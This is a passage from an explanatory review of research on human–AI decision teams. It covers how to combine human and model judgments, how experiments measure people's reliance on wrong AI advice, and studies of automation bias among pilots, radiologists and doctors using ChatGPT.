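Peng and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows cancer. Each party gives a probability, and these probabilities are calibrated, so of the scans that a party rates as 80% likely to show cancer, 80% do. A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into one answer, for example by averaging them or by following the party whose probability is further from 50%. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate party, whatever the mix of cases. They prove that a reliable rule must always follow the same party, except when the other party is certain (0%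 or 100%). Any other rule will do worse than both parties on some mix of cases.

The following example, adapted from their proof, has 100 scans.

| Scans | Truth | Radiologist's probability of cancer | Model's probability of cancer | Answer of the more confident party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | Normal | 0% | 0% | Right |
| 12 | Cancer | 80% | 100% | Right |
| 3 | Normal | 80% | 40% | Wrong |
| 2 | Cancer | 100% | 40% | Right |
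| 12 | Cancer | 100% | 80% | Right |
| 3 | Normal | 40% | 80% | Wrong |
| 2 | Cancer | 40% | 100% | Right |

Both parties are calibrated. The radiologist gives 15 scans an 80% chance of cancer, and 12 of them show it. She gives another 5 scans a 40% chance, and 2 of them show it. The same is true of the model. Each makes 5 errors alone and scores 95. Following the more confident party or averaging the two probabilities leads to 6 errors and a score of 94.

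The rule fails because a probability that is calibrated overall may not be calibrated once the other party's probability is known. Most scans to which the radiologist gives an 80% chance of cancer do show cancer, but none do when the model gives 40%. A team with records of past cases could learn that this combination means a normal scan, and score 100. Without records, it could follow the radiologist except when the model is certain, the exception the theorem allows, and score 97. However, a calibrated party can claim certainty only if it is never wrong when it does so, and even 95% confidence is not enough for the theorem's guarantee.

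The theorem is about the worst case. On many mixes of cases, averaging or following the more confident party does better than either party alone. The theorem also covers only rules that use just the two probabilities, whereas a radiologist can look at the scan again. Peng and colleagues note that the result depends on counting right and wrong answers. If the score is the squared error of a probability, averaging never does worse than the less accurate party. They leave open whether the theorem extends to questions with more than two answers, and which restrictions on the mix of cases would make a rule safe.

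### What a team needs to know about its errors

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, show how much a record of past cases can help. They had 145 people and several image classifiers sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. A statistical model used photographs with known answers to estimate how accurate the people and classifiers were, how their confidence related to their accuracy, and how strongly human and classifier judgments were correlated. It then combined one person's answer with one classifier's. On the most distorted photographs, the combined answer was right 74.8% of the time when the model used the confidence and typical mistakes of both, but only 63.6% when it had just their answers.

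The correlation between a person and a classifier was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and a similar figure between two classifiers. A second opinion from a classifier could therefore be more useful than one from another person, even if the classifier was less accurate. But Steyvers and colleagues also found that a mixed pair outperformed both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers only when the person and the classifier were close in accuracy. A lower correlation would allow a larger difference in accuracy, but only up to a limit, even with no correlation. These results show what is possible when software makes the final decision, and a person who sees the same advice may not use it as well.

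Often there is no such record, for instance when a scientist asks a language model to predict an experiment that nobody has run. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when someone can be sure of benefiting from an AI without knowing exactly how accurate it is. They assume that the person knows their own accuracy and how the AI's predictions relate to their own. If the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's, the person can always gain by adjusting their prediction slightly towards whatever is new in the AI's. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when

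*γ* < *δ* × (share of the variation in the person's predictions that is noise)

Here *γ* is the highest plausible covariance between the expert's errors and the AI's, and *δ* is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth. An expert whose predictions contain little noise therefore needs an AI that is very informative or makes errors very different from the expert's.

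Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and models from the GPT-5 family were positively correlated, at 0.96 for forecasts of future events and 0.22 for predictions of social science experiment results. Some correlation is expected in forecasting, because an event that nobody could foresee pushes both errors in the same direction. Prompting the model to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34. Even so, combining human and model forecasts reduced the squared error by only about 6% for the experiments and less than 1% for the events, compared with recalibrated human forecasts.

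People may also fail to notice that their evidence overlaps with the AI's. A doctor who reads an X-ray and then gets the same opinion from an AI may take this as independent confirmation, although both opinions come from the same image. Amin and colleagues model a person who makes this mistake when estimating a quantity. The person knows how precise their own evidence and the AI's are, but treats them as separate. If the person already knows less than half of the AI's evidence, the AI always helps. If they know more than half, a weak AI makes their estimates worse, because they count the shared evidence twice and learn little that is new.

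If the person's evidence is as informative as what they knew before seeing the case, and they already have two-thirds of the AI's evidence, Amin and colleagues' formulas imply that the AI helps only when it is at least 0.67 times as precise as the person. Above about 1.1 times, the AI alone does better than the team. If the person has 85% of the AI's evidence and the two are equally precise, the team's expected squared error is about 4% higher than that of either alone. A team that blends two estimates rather than choosing between them can therefore do worse than both, even if it doesn't prefer wrong advice to right advice. Nobody has yet measured this overlap in evidence on real tasks, so it is unclear how often teams lose accuracy in this way.

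## How experiments measure reliance on wrong advice

Wrong advice overturns a correct judgment only when the person would have been right without it. Researchers can record what someone decides after seeing the advice, but they also need to know what that person would have decided without it. The main experimental designs differ in how researchers find this out.

### Comparing work with and without AI

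One method is to randomly assign people to work with or without the AI. Worledge and colleagues did this in their study of default judgments. The two groups of law students worked in separate rooms and reviewed 12 cases each, on websites that differed only in whether they showed the AI's output. Because assignment was random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance is an effect of the AI.

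This design compares different people, so it measures the net effect of the advice and cannot show that anyone changed their mind. Suppose unaided people are right on 12 of the 20 items that the AI gets wrong, and aided people are right on 6. The advice may have overturned six correct judgments, or it may have overturned eight and led people to recheck and fix two mistakes. To estimate over-reliance, Worledge and colleagues looked for cases in which an aided student accepted a wrong recommendation and an unaided student had judged correctly. But two students can disagree without any AI, so these cases are evidence of over-reliance only if they outnumber the reverse cases, in which the aided student rejected the wrong recommendation and the unaided student made the mistake.

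Separate groups also have to be large, because differences in skill between people can hide the effect of the AI. This is expensive when the participants are experts. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists and still considered separate groups impractical unless the effect was very large. Instead, each radiologist worked under four conditions: with a chest X-ray alone, with AI predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. In one version of the experiment, radiologists saw different patients under each condition. In another, they read every patient's X-ray under all four conditions, waiting at least two weeks before reading the same X-ray again.

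When the same radiologist reads the same image with and without AI, differences in skill and difficulty largely cancel out. The gap between readings is meant to let the radiologist forget the earlier one, but it may be too short. Practice could also improve the later readings. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order affected the quality of diagnoses, although radiologists became faster as they got used to the software. Even if the radiologist has forgotten the earlier reading, a changed answer does not prove that the AI changed it, because a radiologist may read the same image differently on two occasions.

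### Answering first, or seeing the advice at once

Agarwal and colleagues also tried a version in which radiologists read each case unaided and then again with the AI. Laboratory studies commonly use this answer-first design. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, make a yes-or-no prediction and rate their confidence in it. They then see the AI's prediction with an explanation, and must pick out the features the AI highlighted to show that they have read the explanation. Finally, they predict again and give a new confidence rating.

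When participants answer once before seeing the AI's advice and again after, researchers can count how often they switch from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this design. The design cannot show that the advice caused every switch, since some people change their minds when they get a second look. Researchers could measure how often that happens by having another group answer twice without advice.

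A more serious concern is that answering first may change the behaviour researchers want to measure. Someone who has committed to an answer has examined the case and has a position to defend, so wrong advice may sway them less. If so, answer-first studies underestimate the harm from software that shows its output immediately. Four of the 22 studies included a version that showed the advice at once. This is closer to how many people get AI advice at work, but researchers then need unaided readings from another group or another day.

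### Where the wrong advice comes from

A good model is rarely wrong, so researchers often plant errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Planting errors lets researchers choose which items are wrong and show everyone the same errors. The results measure how people respond to those planted errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a real model makes. Seven of the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed simulated the AI.

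Experiments can also use a model's real errors but show them more often. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their model was right on 86% of reviews, but they chose the reviews shown to participants so that it was right on only half.

Worledge and colleagues used the model's own errors at their natural rate, so they had few errors to study for some of the legal requirements. Their assistant was wrong on about 27 of 204 reviews of the last payment date but on only about 4 reviews of the sworn declaration, too few to estimate how often people accept wrong advice.

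Field data (records of decisions made at work) have realistic errors and real consequences. But people and cases with AI may differ from those without it, because nobody assigned the AI at random. The records may also lack the right answer for the cases that matter, which economists call the selective labels problem. If a radiologist accepts a model's wrong "normal" and orders no further test, no test result will reveal the mistake. Agarwal and colleagues point out that most chest conditions have no definitive test anyway. In their experiment, a reading was "wrong" if it disagreed with the combined assessments of five experienced radiologists.

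Researchers can avoid selective labels by rechecking every case, whatever the original decision. For their audit of Los Angeles debt cases, Worledge and colleagues had three research assistants assess each case independently and took the majority view. Each assessment took about 14 minutes, far longer than the court's review.

### Why a study needs an unaided baseline

Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, registered a trial in which 50 doctors would diagnose six written cases with help from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors would receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases, the other half would receive recommendations with no deliberate errors, and no group would work without AI.

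Suppose that on the three altered cases, doctors score 85% with the correct recommendations and 70% with the wrong ones. The 15-point difference shows that the quality of the advice matters, but we can't tell from these two scores whether the wrong advice made doctors do worse than they would have without any. If unaided doctors would have scored 80%, the wrong advice lowered their score by 10 points. If they would have scored 60%, even the wrong recommendations helped, perhaps by mentioning useful facts alongside the wrong diagnosis.

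The rate at which people reject wrong advice does not show how many of those who accepted it would have been right on their own. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Researchers could get the missing baseline from an unaided group or from the same participants' answers before seeing the advice.

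### Four rates for the same behaviour

The simplest measure is the team's accuracy, calculated separately for items the AI gets right (*a* in the earlier formula) and items it gets wrong (*b*). Subtracting *b* from unaided accuracy on the same items gives the net loss from wrong advice. Researchers who record people's answers before showing them the AI's advice can also count how many correct answers were changed to wrong ones, but they differ in what they divide that count by.

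Suppose an AI is wrong on 20 of 100 two-option items. People are right at first on 12 of those 20, but switch to the AI's answer on 6 of those 12. On the remaining 8 of the 20, their first answer matches the AI's wrong one, and they keep it.

| What researchers count | What they divide by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 overturned correct judgments | 12 correct first answers that met wrong advice | 50% |
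| 6 overturned correct judgments | 20 wrong recommendations | 30% |
| 6 overturned correct judgments | 100 decisions | 6% |
| 14 wrong final answers that match the AI's | 20 wrong recommendations | 70% |

A paper could report any of these figures as the rate of over-reliance. The 50% measures how often people who were right at first switch to the AI's wrong answer. The 30% also depends on how hard the items are. If people had been right at first on only 4 of the 20 items and switched on 2, the 50% would stay the same, but the 30% would fall to 10%. The 6% also depends on the AI's accuracy. If people behaved the same way but the AI was wrong on only 5 items in 100, it would fall to 1.5%. The 70% is over-reliance in the traditional sense, which includes mistakes people had made before they saw the advice.

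Published rates are comparable only if they have the same denominator. Some studies also report a switch fraction, the share of first answers that people changed. It counts both corrections and new mistakes, so a high value could be good or bad. For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards the AI's number.

### A pair of measures for right and wrong advice

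None of the four rates gives people credit for accepting right advice. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed measuring two things together:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person ends up right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stays right.

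In the example above, RSR is 6 out of 12, or 50%. RAIR equals *s* from the previous section, and RSR equals 1 − *w*. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) illustrates why researchers need to measure both RAIR and RSR. Explanations that included similar examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations that only highlighted features, but RSR was lower with examples than without them. The sizes of both effects were very uncertain. Still, researchers who measured only RAIR would have concluded that the examples simply improved reliance.

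Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the AI agrees with the person's first answer, since it is unclear whom the person relied on when the answers match. Their two measures therefore miss any harm done when the AI confirms a mistake. If the first answer and the advice are both wrong and the person then finds the right answer, they count this as collaboration rather than reliance. Raees and Papangelis describe an alternative by Cabitza and colleagues that labels each of the eight combinations of a right or wrong first answer, advice and final answer.

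In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw the AI's answer without an explanation had an RSR of 71.9% and a RAIR of 29.6%. They mostly kept their own answers, switching in 28% of the cases where switching was a mistake and 30% of the cases where it was correct. These similar rates suggest that they hardly distinguished between good and bad advice. RAIR and RSR add up to 1.01, compared with 1 for someone who cannot tell the difference and 1.47 in the data that Riedl and Weidmann analysed. Schemmer and colleagues, however, took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

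### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

People may be unable to score 100% on relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), because the available information may not show whether they or the AI is right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right given this information, and picks the more likely one.

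Guo and colleagues define reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI, and over-reliance as going with the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. The radiologist in an earlier example followed the model in all 34 disagreements because nothing marked the 7 in which it was wrong. By this definition, the radiologist was not over-relying, because the ideal decision-maker would have done the same.

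The method uses four scores. *R*₀ is the score of the human alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher. *R* is the ideal decision-maker's score. *B* is the score that people achieve. *R*ₘ is the best possible score for someone who goes with the AI exactly as often as those people did. The shortfall then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

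Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong items.

In the earlier example of 100 scans, the model alone scores 90 and the radiologist alone 84. They disagree on 18 scans, with the model right on 12 and the radiologist on 6. If the images contain enough information to choose correctly every time, *R* is 96. The radiologist follows the model in 15 of the 18 disagreements, and the model is right in 11 of those. The team therefore scores 78 + 11 + 2 = 91, where 78 is the number of scans both got right and 2 is the number of disagreements in which the radiologist correctly kept their own answer. Following the model in the best 15 cases would score 78 + 12 + 3 = 93. The reliance loss is (96 − 93)/6, or 50% of the possible gain over the model alone, and the discrimination loss is (93 − 91)/6, or 33%. The team achieves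 the remaining 17%.

Separating how often people follow the AI from when they follow it can change what researchers conclude. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations in their 2021 experiment failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the logical reasoning task and found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. Telling those participants to trust the AI less would therefore have improved their performance little unless it also helped them choose when to trust it less.

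The benchmark can also show that an experiment had little chance of finding synergy. In Lai and Tan's 2019 study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's, they would have scored only slightly higher than the AI alone.

In 2021, Fogliato and colleagues asked online participants to assess the risk that a defendant would be re-arrested. Some answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, and others saw it immediately. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed this experiment against the benchmark and found that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. This means they followed the AI at closer to the ideal rate but were no better at choosing when to follow it. This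 is only one experiment, but it suggests that researchers should be careful about applying answer-first results to software that shows its advice at once.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with scans or texts, because researchers see each case only a few times and cannot tell how predictable its answer was. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues assumed that the ideal decision-maker could have known the answers in the data, which makes *R* too high and can mean people are blamed for errors that nobody could have avoided. They also calculated a lower estimate by grouping similar cases, and reached the same conclusions.

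Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* that judging decisions with hindsight causes a related problem. In an example based on theirs, a person loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain without an umbrella and 50 for carrying one on a dry day. If the chance of rain is 40%, a person who carries the umbrella loses 30 points on average, and one who leaves it at home loses 40. Carrying it is the better decision, but a measure based on outcomes would record it as a mistake on the 60% of such days when it stays dry.

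### How far the results apply outside the experiment

Error rates in these experiments are often far above those of a useful product, so reliance that would clearly help with the real product can look slightly harmful in the experiment. Schemmer and colleagues' participants saw wrong advice half the time, and their average accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9% after they saw advice without explanations, a change that was not significant. If they had seen the model at its true accuracy of 86%, had switched at the same rates and had initially been equally accurate on the reviews it got right and wrong, they would have gained about 9 points.

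People might have switched at different rates if errors had been rarer. Frequent errors can make participants more suspicious than they would be at work, where a long run of correct advice may lead them to stop checking. An experiment with many errors could therefore underestimate how readily people accept a rare one, even though it overestimates how many errors they meet.

The stakes in these experiments are usually low. Schemmer and colleagues paid participants a base rate of €5.83, plus 12 cents for each correct decision. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely less when the reward for being right justifies the effort of checking, so participants offered a small bonus may accept advice that they would examine at work. But professionals with a long queue of cases may have less time to check than participants in a study.

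In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online workers, and many of the tasks had nothing to do with their expertise. Someone who can barely do a task alone makes few correct judgments that the AI could overturn and has little basis for rejecting its advice.

Each person also sees few items. In the hotel-review experiment, everyone judged 16 reviews, and the AI was wrong on 8. Participants were right on their own a little over half the time, so a typical person had only four or five correct answers that wrong advice could change. Switching one of them to the AI's answer changes that person's RSR by 20 to 25 percentage points. Averages over 100 people are much steadier, but one person's score is too imprecise to show much about that person.

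The unaided baseline can be unrealistic. In a random sample of 92 real requests for default judgment, Worledge and colleagues found 6 with defects serious enough for rejection, but the court had granted all 92. Unaided students in their experiment rejected 73% of cases with such defects. The students had more time than court staff and an explicit checklist, which may have improved their performance. Compared with the court's actual practice, the assistant might help more than it did in the experiment. It might also do more harm if staff with four minutes per case have no time to open the citations.

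### Scoring corrections and false alarms together

Peh and colleagues propose a work-sample test that could help employers judge how well a particular person checks an AI's work. Candidates do realistic job tasks with a live AI assistant. The test scores catching errors together with leaving correct output alone, because counting only caught errors would reward candidates for changing everything.

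In one type of task, the candidate checks a draft written by the AI. Software inserts errors after the model has finished, because the model refused when the designers instructed it to state a falsehood. The errors imitate common faults in machine-written summaries, such as adding a claim that the source does not support or omitting something important. Peh and colleagues suggest scoring the result with a measure from signal detection theory:

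*d*′ = *z*(share of errors corrected) − *z*(share of correct statements changed)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes about 0.84. Suppose a draft has 5 errors and 20 correct statements. A candidate who corrects 4 errors and changes 2 correct statements has a *d*′ of about 2.1. A candidate who corrects 4 errors but also changes 16 correct statements has a *d*′ of 0. Both correct 80% of the errors, but the second is as likely to change a correct statement as an error. To pass under the proposed grading rules, a candidate must both correct the errors and leave correct statements alone.

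*d*′ measures how well people spot errors, separately from how willing they are to make changes. How willing they should be depends on how common errors are and on how harmful it is to miss an error or to change something correct. If errors are much more common in a test than on the job, the willingness that works best in the test will be too high on the job.

A candidate might also ask the AI to do the checking. In Peh and colleagues' simulations, a current model corrected every error in a draft whenever it also had the source, so the score on such a task would measure the AI's ability rather than the candidate's. They therefore run the AI alone on each task first, and call the success rate of the best low-effort strategy the "AI floor". A task with a floor of 50% gives a third as much information about candidates of middling ability for that task as it would with a floor of zero, so the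 test needs three times as many tasks for the same precision. They currently screen each new task with five runs. Even if the AI fails all five, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate of the strategy tested is below 45%.

The test's designers graded 155 responses copied straight from the AI, and one reached the passing standard. All the evidence so far comes from simulated candidates, and nobody has compared test scores with supervisors' judgments of people's real work. Peh and colleagues work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing the test as a commercial product.

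## Automation bias

Automation bias is one long-standing explanation for why people accept wrong advice from AI. It is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of information. Psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s while studying how people use cockpit computers.

### Commission and omission errors

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, describes two kinds of error. A commission error happens when someone follows a wrong output without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a radiologist makes a commission error by calling a woman back because the model drew a box around normal tissue, and an omission error by missing a tumour because the model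 left it unmarked.

Whether a mistake counts as a commission error or an omission error depends partly on how the software presents its output. If a model labels a scan with a tumour "normal" and a radiologist agrees, the radiologist has followed a wrong output, which is a commission error. If the model simply draws no box and the radiologist misses the same tumour, that is an omission error. A radiologist may also miss an unmarked tumour because it is hard to see, so the miss is evidence of automation bias only if people without the software would have been more likely to notice it.

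### Complacency and reasonable deference

Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little. If a reactor's pressure can become dangerous in ten minutes, an operator who checks the gauges once an hour is complacent, even if nothing goes wrong. Complacency often leads to omission errors, since people rarely notice problems when they aren't looking. Automation bias is broader because it also covers how people respond to the system's recommendations.

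Automation bias is hard to distinguish from reasonable deference. Suppose a person always follows an aid that is right in 95% of cases, far more often than the person would be alone. Every error in the other 5% will look like automation bias, but following the aid may be as sensible as it was for the radiologist who followed the model in all 34 disagreements because nothing indicated when it was wrong.

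What would make this a bias is contrary evidence that was available and cheap to check. Suppose a mistake takes 100 minutes to put right, and a two-minute check would reveal 80% of the aid's errors. Checking every case would save an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 minutes per case, twice what it costs, so a person who never checks is relying on the aid too much. If the check took ten minutes, never checking would be sensible. The person would behave the same way and make the same errors in both situations. (The calculation assumes that a check never leads someone to reject right advice, which would make checking less worthwhile.)

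When someone accepts a wrong AI output, that alone is weak evidence of automation bias. The evidence is stronger when the person could have seen at a glance that the output was wrong.

### The flight-simulator experiment

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999 as the first study to directly compare cockpit tasks done with and without a computer aid.

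Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a moving target with a joystick, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials of just over eight minutes each. For half of the students, a computer aid announced the events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong directives on six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid was not completely reliable, but that the gauges and the map, which were on the same screen, were always right.

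Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without an aid. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%). Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

The aid nevertheless improved the students' total score, as their average numbers of correct responses show.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
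|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong directive | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka does not report the unaided students' score on the six events with wrong directives, but their total score implies that they got nearly all of them right. This was easy for them because the right response was often to do nothing.

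The aid was right 88% of the time. Students' accuracy rose 13 points when its advice was right and fell 52 points when it was wrong. Per 100 responses, the aid therefore added about 11 correct answers and lost about 6. If students had used an aid with less than about 80% accuracy in the same way, they would have done worse than with no aid. With this one, they did better than students alone and about as well as the aid alone. A team can therefore show strong automation bias and still achieve augmentation.

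On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it had announced 81% of events when it had announced 94%. They still relied on it heavily. They were taking part for course credit, so a wrong button press had little consequence for them, and some may have decided that checking the gauges was not worth the effort.

Professional pilots have more reason to check, but they make similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine, although they later said in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a study by other researchers, 75% of crews with equipment that automatically sensed the aircraft's condition shut down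 an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

### Why people follow a wrong output

Skitka and her colleagues proposed several causes, and their own studies support some of these better than others.

People may follow an aid to save effort, which in the simulator would mean not looking at the gauges. If so, showing them the readings should stop their commission errors. It should make little difference if they already see the gauges but discount them because the readings conflict with the computer's advice.

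In one of Skitka's written scenarios, 70 students imagined flying a plane and hearing a loud bang. A computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed engine 1 working normally and engine 2 failing, and the students had to choose which engine to shut down. They made 18 choices, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to 1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. When the computer and the gauges in the plane differed in reliability, most students followed the more reliable one. These results suggest that students in the simulator followed wrong directives mainly because they had not looked at the gauges.

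However, the scenarios had no joystick task and included the reliability of each source, which people at work rarely know. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* (1998) that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. If a false fire warning can convince a pilot that the other indicators agreed with it, then failing to check those indicators does not fully explain such errors.

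In the scenarios, students also preferred acting to doing nothing. In the reactor scenario, they leaned towards the computer when it recommended a shutdown (0.36) and towards the gauges when the gauges indicated one (−0.38). In the simulator, the wrong directives were to press a button, while the gauges often called for no response. Some of the 65% may therefore reflect a readiness to act unrelated to computers.

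Another proposed cause is that people treat a computer as an authority that knows better than they do. A pilot who has not been following events closely may also doubt their own understanding before they doubt the machine. In the simulator, the more strongly students believed that the aid made them accurate, the more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and commission errors (0.59) they tended to make. But they reported this belief after the session, so following the aid may have caused it. The scenarios are evidence against a general deference to computers, because students did not significantly favour the computer when the gauges were equally reliable.

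Students who thought the aid had given more wrong directives followed fewer of them (correlation −0.44), perhaps because they had to look at the gauges to discover that a directive was wrong. In the text, Skitka interprets this correlation the other way round and concludes that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the labels in her table do not support that reading.

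People also tend to work less hard when they share responsibility, and they may treat an aid as another member of the group. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). The correlation with commission errors was the strongest in the questionnaire, although it has the same timing problem.

A further simulator experiment compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students who worked alone. The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind. This would be expected if each member of a pair relied on the other, but the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, so they may just have been busy.

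Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on automation bias, although it should help if shared responsibility is a cause. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, but conscientiousness might explain both the sense of accountability and the checking.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey put more weight on divided attention. They argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and depend on similar processes. When several tasks compete for attention, both experts and novices shift it away from the one that a machine seems to be handling. The simulator partly fits this account, because the joystick task demanded constant attention. But students with the aid were not significantly better at the joystick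 task than students without it, and they found the session just as difficult, so there is no sign that any attention they withdrew from the gauges helped them elsewhere.

Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiment with pairs partly supports them. Neither telling students that they must check every directive nor adding the word "Verify" to each one made a significant difference. Students whose training described both kinds of error followed fewer wrong directives (2.59 out of 6, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training), but they did not miss significantly fewer of the events that the aid failed to announce. When the aid stays silent, people have no directive to check and so no cue to look.

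Personality explains little of the difference between people in automation bias. Skitka found one trait that correlated with favouring the computer in each of the three scenarios, and each time it was a different one: closed-mindedness for the plane, intolerance of ambiguity for the car and a preference for order for the reactor. Skitka tested so many traits that some of these weak correlations could easily be due to chance.

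### Radiologists who see wrong ratings

Radiologists can examine the image themselves, so they have evidence against a wrong AI rating in front of them. Dratsch and colleagues ran a mammography experiment in which some of the ratings were deliberately wrong. The ratings used BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms each group rated correctly.

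| Radiologists | AI rating right | AI rating wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Even very experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's rating was wrong. Radiologists were about 80% accurate when the AI's advice was correct, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who carry out ultrasound scans. The difference may overstate the harm of wrong advice compared with having no AI, because the 80% figure includes any benefit from correct advice.

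The AI rated 12 of the 40 mammograms wrongly, so copying its every rating would have scored 70%. Overall accuracy works out to about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists and 71% for the very experienced ones. The inexperienced radiologists followed the AI too much when it was wrong, but they scored below it because they also misrated about a fifth of the mammograms it rated correctly.

It is debatable how biased the inexperienced radiologists were. They had just seen the system get ten ratings right in a row and may have had good reason to trust it more than themselves. Very experienced radiologists can probably check a rating faster and more reliably, so they have less excuse for deferring to a wrong one.

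In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans, both with and without AI. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones.

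Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on the most experienced readers. The type of output may also matter, because an expert can quickly inspect a single spot marked by AI, whereas a rating of a whole mammogram does not show where to look.

### Doctors who consult ChatGPT

*Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that the fluent prose of language models makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested the idea directly.

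In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors with AI training are still vulnerable to a chatbot's errors. The trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and had the same basic design as the one Akhtar and colleagues registered. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as ordinary medical resources.

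Half of the doctors could see ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could see versions with planted errors in three cases. Three doctors then scored each answer, without knowing which group it came from, on the range of diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

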